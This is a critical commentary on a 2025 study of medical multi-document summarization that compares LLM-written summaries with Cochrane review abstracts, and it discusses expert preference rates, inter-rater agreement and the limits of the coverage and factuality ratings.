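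In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (Hsu, Mei and Wang, 2025), four experts with biomedical training compared summaries on 30 topics. Three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Mistral-7B, wrote most of them. The human-written references were the results and conclusions from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many medical studies. The abstracts won only 20% of their comparisons overall and 9% for clarity, but 58% for relevance to the topic. The experts may have preferred the models' summaries overall because they were easier to read.

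The experts' agreement also varied greatly by question. Kappa was 0.63 for which summary was more complex, 0.38 for overall preference and −0.03 for relevance. An organiser who kept only the questions with high agreement would drop relevance, although it is closer than complexity to what a doctor needs from a summary. Agreement on relevance may have been low partly because all the summaries were on topic, which would have left the experts little basis for choosing between them.

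Two other experts rated how well each summary covered ten of the underlying studies and how accurately it reflected them. They agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.52, though the paper is inconsistent about which kappa is for coverage and which is for factuality. On a five-point scale, the Cochrane abstracts averaged 3.07 for coverage and 2.30 for factuality, lower than every group of model summaries that these experts graded.

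The experts chose the ten studies at random and judged factuality by how accurately the summary reflected each study's main claim, so a poor rating does not show that the Cochrane abstracts were full of errors. A review may reasonably leave out a small or badly designed study, or combine its result with 20 others, and its abstract would then reflect that study poorly. The models had an advantage on this test because they had summarised a list of single-sentence claims from the studies.

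Hsu and colleagues found that ratings for coverage and factuality did not correlate with the experts' preferences, and suggest that these qualities may not drive preference. For Mistral-7B, coverage fell by 0.61 and factuality by 0.56 when the claims were organised by topic, but the model's share of wins did not fall. Both drops are less than twice their standard errors, so they may be due to chance. Even if they are real, the experts' preference wouldn't make the less accurate summary better for a doctor choosing a treatment.
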